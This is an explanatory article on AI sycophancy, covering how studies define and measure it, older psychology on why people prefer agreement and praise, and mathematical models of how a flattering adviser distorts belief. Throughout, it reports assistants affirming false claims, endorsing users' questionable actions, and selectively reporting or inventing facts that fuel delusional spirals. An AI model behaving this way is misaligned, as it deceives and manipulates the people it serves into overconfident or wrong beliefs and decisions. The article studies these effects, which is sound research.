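# What sycophantic AI does to the people who use it: effects on beliefs, confidence and behaviour

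## What sycophancy is and how its effects on people are studied

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with, praise or validate its users more than the facts or the situation warrant. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write fluent replies from large amounts of text. People consult them about money, illness, job applications and quarrels at home. ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Sycophancy drew wide public attention in 2025, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an April update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

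Early research treated sycophancy as a fault in the model, which gives a worse answer because the user seems to want it. Newer studies, mostly from 2025 and 2026, examine how sycophancy affects users. Someone who hears "you're right" from a machine that seems impartial may become more confident in a mistake. They may also discount the flattery and learn some useful facts.

In everyday English, a sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain. AI researchers use the word without implying a motive. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a human flatterer acts on purpose, whereas a language model's agreeableness comes from its training data and the goals its developers set in training. They also note that human flattery often has an audience, who may laugh at it, while usually nobody else sees a user's conversation with an assistant.

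### The main forms

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that the term "sycophancy" covers quite different behaviours. They sort these by whether the assistant responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through omission, framing and tone. Four forms matter most for the experiments on users.

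The first form of sycophancy that researchers studied was agreement with a false claim. For example, a user writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my cold, won't they?", and the assistant answers, "Yes, they should help." Often the assistant gives the correct answer at first and backs down only when the user objects.

An assistant can also endorse something the user did. For example, a user writes, "I read my sister's diary because she was being secretive. That was fair, wasn't it?" The assistant replies that the user was worried and did what anyone would do. No reference book can settle whether this reply is wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim. An assistant can even flatter users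 while contradicting them, as when a user confesses, "I think I did something wrong", and it answers, "You did what's right for you".

Sycophancy is easier to spot when the assistant praises the user. For example, a user shares a short story with a plot hole and asks for comments, and the assistant replies "You have a rare gift" without mentioning the plot hole.

Sycophancy is hardest to catch when the assistant accepts the user's framing. For example, a user asks, "How do I get my flatmate to stop being so selfish about the kitchen?", and the assistant offers five tactics for dealing with selfish people. Every tactic may be sensible, and the reply contains no compliment, but the assistant has accepted without question that the flatmate is selfish.

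Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They then rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and one researcher's ratings poorly predicted another's. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but language that conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. This disagreement affects how models are ranked. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model covered by one standard test, which measures whether models give way to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic covered by another, which measures social validation. Different experiments on "sycophantic AI" may likewise have exposed people to different behaviours.

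### Warmth and justified agreement

Warmth and sycophancy are separate traits. If a user with a cold asks whether antibiotics will help, "That sounds miserable, but antibiotics do nothing against a cold" is both kind and correct, while a curt "Yes" is neither. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They found that the two traits tend to occur together. When they retrained five models to write more warmly, error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When users also stated a wrong belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. Retraining three of the models on the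 same conversations in a cold style caused no comparable loss of accuracy. To study agreement alone, experimenters therefore have to hold tone constant.

Not all agreement is sycophantic. An AI should agree with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or impossible to verify externally, and counts a reply as a failure only when it does not challenge a claim that needed correction. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) uses a scale of critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic responses, and treats the moderate validation in the middle as socially appropriate.

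Researchers have no set of correct answers for personal conflicts, so they need something else to compare models' responses with. Cheng and colleagues used human responses, including verdicts from an online forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong. The models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### How training can favour agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then train a preference model to predict those choices, and adjust the assistant towards replies that this model scores highly. If the raters like agreement even slightly more than they should, the training rewards agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave this idea its first substantial test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs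 of replies from human preference data held by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and calculated which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies. Selecting replies more strictly with Claude 2's preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was also present before preference training began, so this training cannot be the whole cause.

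Later data suggest that people's preference for agreeable replies is weaker still. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human choices. For each set, they took the share of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable of two replies and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest when the user was right and agreement was warranted. Exceptions included votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, where the gap reached 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Still, these figures seem too weak to justify the confidence of the 88.7% of experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues who agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy.

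### A typical experiment

Most researchers study how sycophancy affects users by changing the assistant's manner and comparing the people who talked to each version. The live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues is a good example of this method. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint, describes the procedure in detail.

The researchers recruited 1,713 people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They screened out 881 who could not recall a personal conflict very similar to one of four described to them, such as excluding someone or meddling in another person's business. Another 32 failed an attention check. The remaining 800 received $4 each for about twenty minutes.

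Each person then used one of two assistants, chosen at random. The causal claim depends on this random assignment. With hundreds of people in each group, traits such as stubbornness, loneliness and enthusiasm for AI are spread about evenly, so a sizeable difference between the groups afterwards most likely comes from the assistant.

Both assistants were GPT-4o with different system prompts, the hidden instructions that set how an assistant behaves in a conversation. One prompt told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to treat them as the opposite. The team checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products do. Without such a check, an experiment may show only the effects of exaggerated flattery.

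Participants described their conflict and discussed it freely with the assistant for eight rounds. They then answered questions, on scales from 1 to 7, about how right they had been, whether they should apologise, how good the replies were and whether they would use the assistant again. Finally, the researchers explained the deception and made clear that the assistant's stance was not a real judgement of anyone's behaviour.

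Some research teams record people's views both before and after the conversation, which lets them measure change in each person. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had participants return every other day for three weeks.

### What each comparison can show

Suppose people who talked to a sycophantic assistant rate how right they are at 5.5 out of 7, and people who talked to a challenging assistant, one that questions the user's view, rate themselves at 4.5. The assistant's manner made a difference of one point, but we can't tell from these two ratings whether flattery raised the first or criticism lowered the second.

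A neutral assistant, which sets out several perspectives and takes no side, comes closer to isolating the effect of affirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues chose it as their main comparison for that reason, and gave every version the same instructions on tone. But neutrality is hard to achieve. Cheng and colleagues say their experiments had no neutral group because "neutral" replies to someone describing a conflict often came across as implicit approval.

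The default assistant, a model not instructed to be more or less agreeable, represents what people already use. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used an unmodified GPT-5.1 for one of their five groups. Comparing it with a sycophantic version shows the effect of extra flattery. But a default assistant may already flatter, so finding no difference between the two would not show that flattery is harmless.

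To show whether consulting an assistant leaves people better or worse off, a study needs a no-AI control group that answers the same questions without talking to an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann assigned participants to no chat, to a baseline assistant or to a more sycophantic one. Comparing an assistant with no chat measures the combined effect of everything in the conversation, including facts, counterarguments and time to think. A sycophantic assistant could therefore leave people better off than no assistant but worse off than a franker one.

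### Reading the numbers

An invented example illustrates most of the statistics. Two groups of 200 people rate how right they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The group that used a sycophantic AI averages 5.0, and the group that used a neutral one averages 4.4. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, is 1.5 within each group.

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one or more other factors. The simplest one here gives a coefficient of 0.6 for the sycophantic assistant, which is the gap between the averages in scale points. If the researchers add age or attitudes to AI, the coefficient becomes the estimated gap between people who are alike in those respects. Some papers also convert such gaps to percentages, and 0.6 is about 14% of 4.4. These percentages need care because they depend on where the scale starts. The same answers on a scale from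 0 to 6 would give about 18%.

Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so a gap of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 give a d of 0.4. It lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. They usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. As an example of a small effect, Ibrahim and colleagues report a d of 0.20 for averages of 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a gap of about a fifth of a point.

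Repeating the study with another 400 people would not give a gap of exactly 0.6, so researchers report a confidence interval to show the uncertainty. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.89. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would be wider, from 0.01 to 1.19. Researchers generally call a result statistically significant when the 95% interval excludes zero. If the interval includes zero, there may be no effect, or the effect may be too small for the study to detect.

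Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gives the result they wanted. To guard against this, they can preregister a study by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They can still change the plan later, but readers can see that they did. Batista and Griffiths, for instance, had planned to exclude participants with incomplete answers. They instead recovered partial data from those participants and used a different statistical test, and they disclosed both changes.

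### What the studies measure

To measure belief, political studies often use attitude extremity (how far an opinion lies from the midpoint of its scale), and studies of conflict use perceived rightness (how far people believe they were in the right). Certainty has to be measured separately, because a person can become more certain of an opinion without changing it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured both extremity and certainty in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, while Batista and Griffiths asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely their current answer was to be correct.

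Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions, which go a step beyond opinions. They asked participants which way they were leaning, let some of them consult an assistant, and recorded the final choice. Advice produces convergence if people who leaned opposite ways end up closer together than they would have without it, and divergence if they end up further apart.

Studies of conduct towards others usually measure repair intention, a stated willingness to apologise, make amends or change one's behaviour after a conflict. People who say they should apologise may not do so, and Cheng and colleagues went a little further by examining letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. The remaining outcome is trust in the assistant. Researchers ask how capable and honest it seemed and whether people would consult it again, which affects how often the other effects could recur.

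## Psychology experiments on why people prefer agreement and praise

Psychologists studied people's liking for agreement and praise long before AI assistants existed. Their experiments used reading lists, staged evaluations and department store leaflets, so they cannot show how strongly an AI assistant affects its users. But they suggest several separate reasons why people might welcome a sycophantic assistant, which lead to different predictions about whom it will affect and when.

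### Choosing information that agrees

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that supports what one already thinks or has done. In a typical experiment, participants first make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. They then see the titles of four articles, two supporting their decision and two opposing it, and pick the ones they want to read.

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies, with just under 8,000 participants, of whether people prefer information that agrees with their views. On average they did (d = 0.36), choosing it roughly twice as often as information that disagreed. Dolores Albarracín took some comfort from this, telling the University of Illinois News Bureau that about one time in three people "are willing to seek out the other side".

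The average hides large differences between circumstances. A negative d in this table means that people preferred the opposing information.

| What varied | Preference for agreeable information (d) |
|---|---|
| Link between the issue and the person's values | 0.51 if strong, 0.24 if weak |
| The person's closed-mindedness | 0.69 if high, 0.11 if low |
| The person's confidence in their view | 0.23 if high, 0.45 if low |
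| Practical consequences for the person | 0.39 if important, 0.35 if not |
| Which information was more useful for the task | 0.54 if the agreeable, 0.38 if neither, −0.39 if the opposing |

The last row shows that people will look for disagreement when they have a use for it. Participants preparing for a debate, for instance, chose their opponents' arguments because they would have to answer them. The evidence for this reversal comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis. Important consequences, such as a prize for a correct choice, made no reliable difference, so high stakes alone may not make people want franker advice.

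Hart and colleagues had predicted the result for confidence, reasoning that people who doubt they can answer an objection have more reason to avoid hearing it. People who ask an assistant for advice are often unsure, so they may be especially drawn to a reassuring answer.

Reassurance might make people more open-minded, but the evidence is weak. The preference for agreeable information was 0.16 among people who had just received support for their view and 0.38 among those who had received neither support nor challenge. But when Hart and colleagues looked only at studies that had varied support or challenge themselves, the figures were 0.16 with support and 0.15 with neither, so the larger difference may come from other features of the studies.

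Most of this research is old, with a median publication year of 1981, and 84% of the groups consisted of university students. The participants could also see from the titles which side each article took, whereas an assistant's reply has no such label. In a 1965 review, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and David Sears distinguished between people who seek out agreeable information and people who happen to be surrounded by it. Users of a sycophantic assistant are in the second group, because even someone who wanted a balanced answer would get an agreeable one.

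### Looking for supporting cases

Selective exposure is one part of confirmation bias, which Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review, *Confirmation Bias*, describes as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. Hart and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found people also remember information slightly better when it agrees with their views (d = 0.23).

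Some of this bias has nothing to do with wanting to be right. The classic demonstration is a puzzle published by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, which Batista and Griffiths describe as background to their own work. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and try to work it out by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" typically proposes 8, 10, 12 and is told that it fits. The real rule is "increasing numbers", so 1, 2, 3 would also fit. But people seldom test sets that would break their own rule, so they become surer of a rule that is too narrow each time a set fits.

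Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, and it is often sensible. For example, you might look for which of thirty switches controls a lamp by flipping the one you suspect. The strategy fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, because every test then comes out positive even though the guess is wrong.

People search for information in the same way. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people who suspect caffeine is harmful type "caffeine health risks" and do not notice that the query is one-sided. Unlike a search engine, which can return only pages that somebody has already written, a language model can produce a new supporting example for almost any idea. Batista and Griffiths therefore adapted Wason's puzzle for chatbots. If they are right about the mechanism, even a user who does not want flattery could become overconfident.

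### Praise that contradicts a person's self-image

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether everyone prefers praise. Self-enhancement theory holds that people want praise because they want to think well of themselves. Self-verification theory, which William Swann developed in the 1980s, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because a stable self-image makes the world predictable. Both theories predict that people with a high opinion of themselves will want praise, which is pleasant and matches their self-image. But Swann's theory predicts that people with a low opinion of themselves will prefer criticism they think is accurate.

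Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, tested this with 106 students, five of whom they later excluded for being suspicious. The students had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a large group on a test of social confidence. Each read aloud while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later, the student received a handwritten assessment that the researchers had prepared in advance. It described the student as either socially confident and at ease with strangers or anxious and lacking confidence.

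The students rated the accuracy of the assessment on a scale from 5 to 45. Those with a positive self-image gave the favourable version 32.5 and the unfavourable one 10.5. Those with a negative self-image gave the favourable version 20.6 and the unfavourable one 29.2. Favourable assessments left both groups in a better mood, so students with a negative self-image enjoyed the praise more even though they believed the criticism more. They still rated the praise as much more accurate than students with a positive self-image rated the criticism.

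Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy*, reviewed the studies that could distinguish between the two theories. According to Seih et al. (2013), the review found that people's feelings about feedback fit self-enhancement theory, while their judgements of it fit self-verification theory. *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback* describes an experiment in which 172 people received good or bad marks on an anagram test, and the results generally supported the same division. Ayduk et al., in *Consistency over flattery*, think the conclusion about feelings may be premature, because the earlier studies relied entirely on self-reported emotions.

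Kwang and Swann also found that people seem to give up self-verification when they risk rejection. They are more willing to hear criticism that matches their view of themselves from someone who is unlikely to leave, such as a spouse in a secure marriage. A chatbot cannot leave its user, so if the same principle applies, people with a low opinion of themselves should feel free to prefer one that gives frank answers. Too much praise can also put off people who like themselves. In one study that Kwang and Swann cite, people with positive self-images were less intimate with spouses who rated them extremely highly.

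Suppose a user believes she writes badly, and her assistant tells her she has a rare gift. Self-enhancement theory predicts that she will welcome the compliment and come back for more, while self-verification theory predicts that she will doubt it and think less of the assistant's judgement, even if it cheers her up. The assistant cannot both praise her writing and agree with her about it. If her writing is in fact good, an assistant that simply agreed it was poor would also be sycophantic, and she might find that assistant more convincing.

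### Flattery that people see through

Swann has said that knowing praise is insincere spoils it: "People don't like to trade in falsity" (*Work of Psychologist Featured in Washington Post*, University of Texas at Austin, 2007). Experiments on flattery suggest that this knowledge reduces the effect of praise less than one might hope.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance. Even so, they felt better, rated their own performance more highly and thought better of the computer than people who received plain feedback. Their responses resembled those of the sincerely praised group, but with only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere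 and insincere praise. It still shows that a computer's compliments can have these effects even when there is no conversation and the compliments do not seem sincere.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), studied flattery with an obvious motive. They gave people a department store leaflet that complimented readers on their taste in clothes. According to HKUST (2010), some participants then had five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others had no time limit. The hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far higher.

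According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, Chan and Sengupta conclude that people form two attitudes, a quick, favourable reaction and a considered judgement that allows for the store's motive. The second does not erase the first. Another experiment tested which attitude guides behaviour. Participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided immediately and 80% of those who came back three days later to decide. Over time, the suspicion seems to have weakened more than the warm feeling.

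The effect also depended on how people felt about themselves beforehand. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants were less susceptible to the flattery after writing about a trait they valued in themselves, and more susceptible after writing about something they wanted to change. This supports the idea that flattery works by meeting a need for self-esteem. It also suggests that people may be more susceptible to an assistant's flattery after a humiliating day at work than after a promotion.

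These studies were small, with 55 students in one of them according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, and the stakes were trivial. They also measured attitudes to the flatterer, and participants may have warmed to the store without believing that they dressed better than other people. The results therefore apply more directly to whether people like an assistant and return to it than to whether they accept its view of a quarrel. If liking a flatterer and believing it are separate, telling users that an assistant flatters them should change their opinion of it more than its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chatbots.

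### Valuing a belief for its own sake

Economists also have an explanation for why people might choose a flatterer. In standard models, a belief is valuable only because it helps someone make good decisions, but in models with belief-based utility, people also gain or lose directly from what they believe, for example about their talent, health or honesty.

Suppose a novelist would save £200 in competition fees by learning that her book is weak, but would pay £300 to keep believing it is good. By her own standards, she is better off asking a flatterer. If the fees were £400, she would be better off asking a critic. The flattery pleases her only if she believes it, so she also has a reason to avoid finding out what the flatterer tells other novelists.

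On this account, preferring an agreeable assistant need not be a mistake, and users who choose one have not necessarily been fooled. It also implies that people should want honesty once it is useful enough. Albarracín gave the example of buyers who love a house but still pay for an inspection. The debate experiments fit this prediction well. The finding that important consequences did not reduce selective exposure fits less well, unless participants thought the opposing articles would not help them choose.

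### Why agreement looks like competence

Agreement can also change what people think of an adviser. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term naive realism for people's conviction that they see the world as it really is. People with this conviction expect other fair-minded people to agree with them, and suspect those who disagree of being ill-informed or biased. People also tend to think they are less prone to bias than others, according to research that Kwang and Swann cite. An assistant will then seem objective to them if it shares their view and slanted if it questions it.

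In the one-way mirror experiment, students rated an evaluator as more competent when the evaluator's verdict matched their view of themselves, though they knew almost nothing else about the evaluator. On a scale from 4 to 36, confident students gave an average of 26.3 to an evaluator who called them confident and 12.1 to one who did not. Students with a negative self-image gave an average of 22.5 to a critical evaluator and 18.2 to a favourable one.

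Treating agreement as a sign of expertise can be reasonable. If you are 80% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, an expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with you 74% of the time, and a guesser who is right half the time will agree 50% of the time. If your adviser is equally likely to be either, a "yes" should raise your estimate of the chance that they are the expert from 50% to about 60%, and a "no" should lower it to about 34%. The surer you are to begin with, the more a disagreement should count against the adviser.

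The reasoning fails if the adviser would have agreed with anything. Agreement is then no evidence of competence, but a user who does not know this will trust the adviser more each time it agrees. This mistake does not involve vanity, so it could affect people who sincerely want the truth.

### Predictions for AI assistants

Taken together, the older research suggests the following predictions, which experiments with AI assistants can test:

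1. Most people will prefer a sycophantic assistant to a franker one, but only by a moderate margin. The margin will be wider on questions tied to their values, and it will shrink or reverse when they need opposing arguments for a task.
2. Raising the stakes will not by itself make people seek franker advice.
3. An assistant that supplies only supporting examples will make users more certain without making them more accurate, even if it never pays a compliment.
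4. Users with a low opinion of themselves will enjoy praise but doubt its accuracy. If self-enhancement governs judgement as well as mood, they will believe it as readily as anyone else.
5. Users who recognise flattery will criticise the assistant for it and still be drawn to it, perhaps more so after a few days.
6. Flattery will have a stronger effect on people who have just been reminded of their faults than on people who already feel good about themselves.
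7. Users will rate an assistant that agrees with them as more competent and objective than one that disagrees, and the gap will be widest among those who were surest at the start.
8. If support makes people less defensive, users will be readier to read opposing evidence after an assistant has affirmed them. The evidence for this prediction is the weakest.

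## Mathematical models of how an agreeable adviser changes belief

An adviser who agrees with everything gives no information by agreeing. AI assistants fall somewhere between that extreme and an adviser who never flatters, whose agreement is quite informative. Mathematical models can show how much an assistant's agreement should change a user's mind, and how much it will if the user misjudges the assistant. They show which assumptions lead to harm, but not how real people reason.

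Most of these models use Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The revision depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

### One yes, five yeses and a no

Suppose a tenant is 60% sure that her contract lets her sublet a room, and asks an adviser whether she is right. Among 100 tenants in her position, 60 would be right and 40 wrong. An honest adviser who is correct 80% of the time will agree with 48 of the 60 who are right and 8 of the 40 who are wrong. Of the 56 tenants who hear "yes", 48 are right, so a yes should raise her belief to about 86%.

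Now suppose the adviser agrees automatically half the time and answers honestly otherwise. It will agree with 54 of the tenants who are right and 24 of those who are wrong, so a tenant who hears yes should be only about 69% confident of being right. A tenant who doesn't know about the automatic agreement will still become 86% confident.

A "no" from the agreeable adviser is as informative as one from the honest adviser, because the agreeable one never disagrees automatically. The honest adviser says "no" to 12 tenants who are right and 32 who are wrong, and the agreeable one says "no" to 6 and 16. The proportions are the same, so her belief should fall to about 27% in either case, though she will hear "no" half as often from the agreeable adviser.

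The effect of several replies in a row is easier to calculate with odds. A belief of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Each yes from the honest adviser multiplies the odds by 4 (80% divided by 20%), and each yes from the agreeable one multiplies them by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%).

| What the tenant hears | Honest adviser | Agreeable adviser, tenant aware | Agreeable adviser, tenant unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
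| One yes | 86% | 69% | 86% |
| Five yeses in a row | 99.9% | 92% | 99.9% |
| One no | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The figures for five yeses treat the replies as independent, which overstates the evidence, because asking the same question five times does not produce five separate pieces of evidence. A given adviser may also always be honest or always agree. If half of all advisers are honest and the other half agree with everything, one yes still justifies 69% confidence, but five in a row justify only about 67%, because so many yeses suggest that the adviser agrees with everything.

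### Evidence chosen to fit the user's idea

An assistant can also mislead by supplying examples that fit whatever the user suggests. Batista and Griffiths model a user who has some initial evidence, weighs several hypotheses and tells a chatbot one of them. An unbiased chatbot ignores what she said and draws its examples from the world. As these accumulate, she comes to believe the hypothesis that predicts them best, which will be the true one if she is considering it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws the kind of examples that would be likely if her stated hypothesis were true. She treats them as evidence about the world and updates her beliefs as usual.

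Batista and Griffiths prove that the sycophantic chatbot's examples leave the user's belief unchanged on average. The chance that she sees a given example is the chance that she states a hypothesis multiplied by the chance of the example if that hypothesis were true, summed over all hypotheses. Bayes' rule divides by this same sum, so the two cancel when her updated belief is averaged over all possible examples. Each kind of example turns up exactly as often as she already expected, and evidence that matches expectations cannot shift beliefs on average.

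Suppose each piece of evidence about the tenant's contract points to the right answer 80% of the time. One honest piece will move her belief from 60% to an average of 74% if she is right, and to an average of 39% if she is wrong. Evidence chosen to fit her stated view leaves the average at 60% whether she is right or wrong, so it gives her no information about the contract.

Individual users' beliefs do change, however, because each user receives a run of examples that mostly support one hypothesis and becomes surer of it. If the conversations went on long enough, about 60 in every 100 such tenants would become almost certain that they are allowed to sublet, and the other 40 almost certain that they are not, whatever the contract's terms.

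The result depends on three assumptions:

- The user does not know that the examples depend on what she said. If she did, she would ignore them.
- She states each hypothesis as often as she believes it, so a tenant who is 60% sure says "I think I can sublet" 60% of the time. If tenants always stated the view they currently favoured, about 80 in 100 would end up almost certain that they may sublet. Average belief would then change, but still without regard to the truth.
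- The examples depend only on her hypothesis. Real assistants also draw on facts about the world, and even in the experiment that Batista and Griffiths ran to test their theory, the chatbot's examples had to fit the true rule. A complete lack of progress is therefore an extreme case.

### Conversations that spiral

Reports of people who developed outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations prompted Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, to simulate such conversations. Their user is considering a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

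1. The user states an opinion, choosing between the two answers at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The bot privately gathers two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The bot reports one fact. With a fixed probability, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if that means making something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
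4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0% to 100%. They counted the conversations in which the user at any point became at least 99% confident of the false answer, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

Each reply is weak evidence, so a user who trusts the bot reaches that point only after hearing 12 more replies for the false answer than for the true one. This happens by bad luck in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations with an impartial bot, but in half of conversations with a bot that is always sycophantic. Even a sycophancy rate of 10% produced significantly more spirals than an impartial bot.

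A few early replies happen to favour the false answer, the user then voices that answer more often, and the bot supports it more often, although it is not programmed to persuade anyone. To test whether this loop mattered beyond the false facts themselves, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that made up facts at random. It caused fewer spirals than the agreeable bot at every rate above zero. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, replace Bayes' rule with equations from physics and find a sharper version of the loop, in which beliefs become fixed once flattery and the user's liking for it together pass a threshold.

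### Truthful bots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. In one, the bot may choose which fact to report but may not invent any. Spirals became rarer but still increased with the sycophancy rate, because the bot could select facts that supported the user's answer. When the user voices the false answer, an impartial bot reports a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports that answer, which is 64% of the time. If it had ten facts to choose from, as a real assistant easily might, the figure would be over 99%.

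The other remedy is to warn the user, who then knows how the bot works but has to infer how sycophantic it is from the conversation. Warnings made spirals far rarer. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, points out that the chart for warned users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unaware users. Warned users still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. At higher rates, users recognised the flattery and stopped learning anything from the bot, so their belief stayed close to 50%. When the bot was also restricted to true facts, it misled warned users more often than a lying bot did, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

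These results are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Someone whose 99% confidence is justified is wrong about one time in a hundred, and the warned user knows how the bot works except for its sycophancy rate. Averaged over the rates she considers possible, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is therefore at most about 1%. The large effects occur in users who update their beliefs perfectly but on the false assumption that the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

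The paper reports simulations and does not prove a theorem, although The Decoder headlined its article *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. Chandra and colleagues call the simulation settings arbitrary but plausible, and say the overall pattern does not depend much on them. A user who starts out more confident of the truth spirals less often. The simulated user cannot consult friends, newspapers or a doctor during the 100 rounds.

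The realistic rate of sycophancy is also unclear. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50% to 70% for leading models. But according to Batista and Griffiths, the same research found that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

### Users who expect flattery

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, sycophancy does no harm on average because users expect it and correct for it. Two users each choose a number, such as how much to invest, and lean in opposite directions. The AI estimates the best answer but shifts the estimate it gives each user towards her leaning. Each user subtracts the shift she expects, then combines the result with her own view.

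Suppose one user's estimate is 70, another's is 30, and the AI's is 50. The AI shifts its answer 10 points towards each user's view, so it tells them 60 and 40. If both users expect this shift, they can correct for it and work out that the AI's estimate is 50. If they then give that estimate the same weight as their own, they end up at 60 and 40, just as they would have with an honest AI.

| AI's shift | Shift users expect | Final choices | Gap (40 at the start) |
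|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 65 and 35 | 30 |
| 25 | 10 | 67.5 and 32.5 | 35 |
| 40 | 10 | 75 and 25 | 50 |

Only the unexpected part of the shift affects the gap between the two users, and they end up further apart than they began only if that part is more than half the original gap. The model fits the results of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which sycophantic advice brought choices closer together. But they present the model as a possible explanation of those results, so the fit is not an independent test.

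The argument works best when the AI gives a number, because a user who knows how far the AI shifted its estimate can subtract the shift and recover the original. When the AI answers yes, the user cannot tell whether the yes is automatic or honest. She can give it less weight, but she cannot recover the answer that an honest adviser would have given.

This loss matters even to someone who discounts the adviser's answers perfectly. Suppose the tenant will sublet only if she is at least 65% sure that she may. If her contract forbids it, an honest adviser will wrongly say "yes" 20% of the time, and she will go ahead. The half-automatic adviser will say "yes" 60% of the time. That answer still leaves her 69% sure, so she will go ahead three times as often. Chandra and colleagues liken this kind of effect to a well-known result in economics, that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even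 when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

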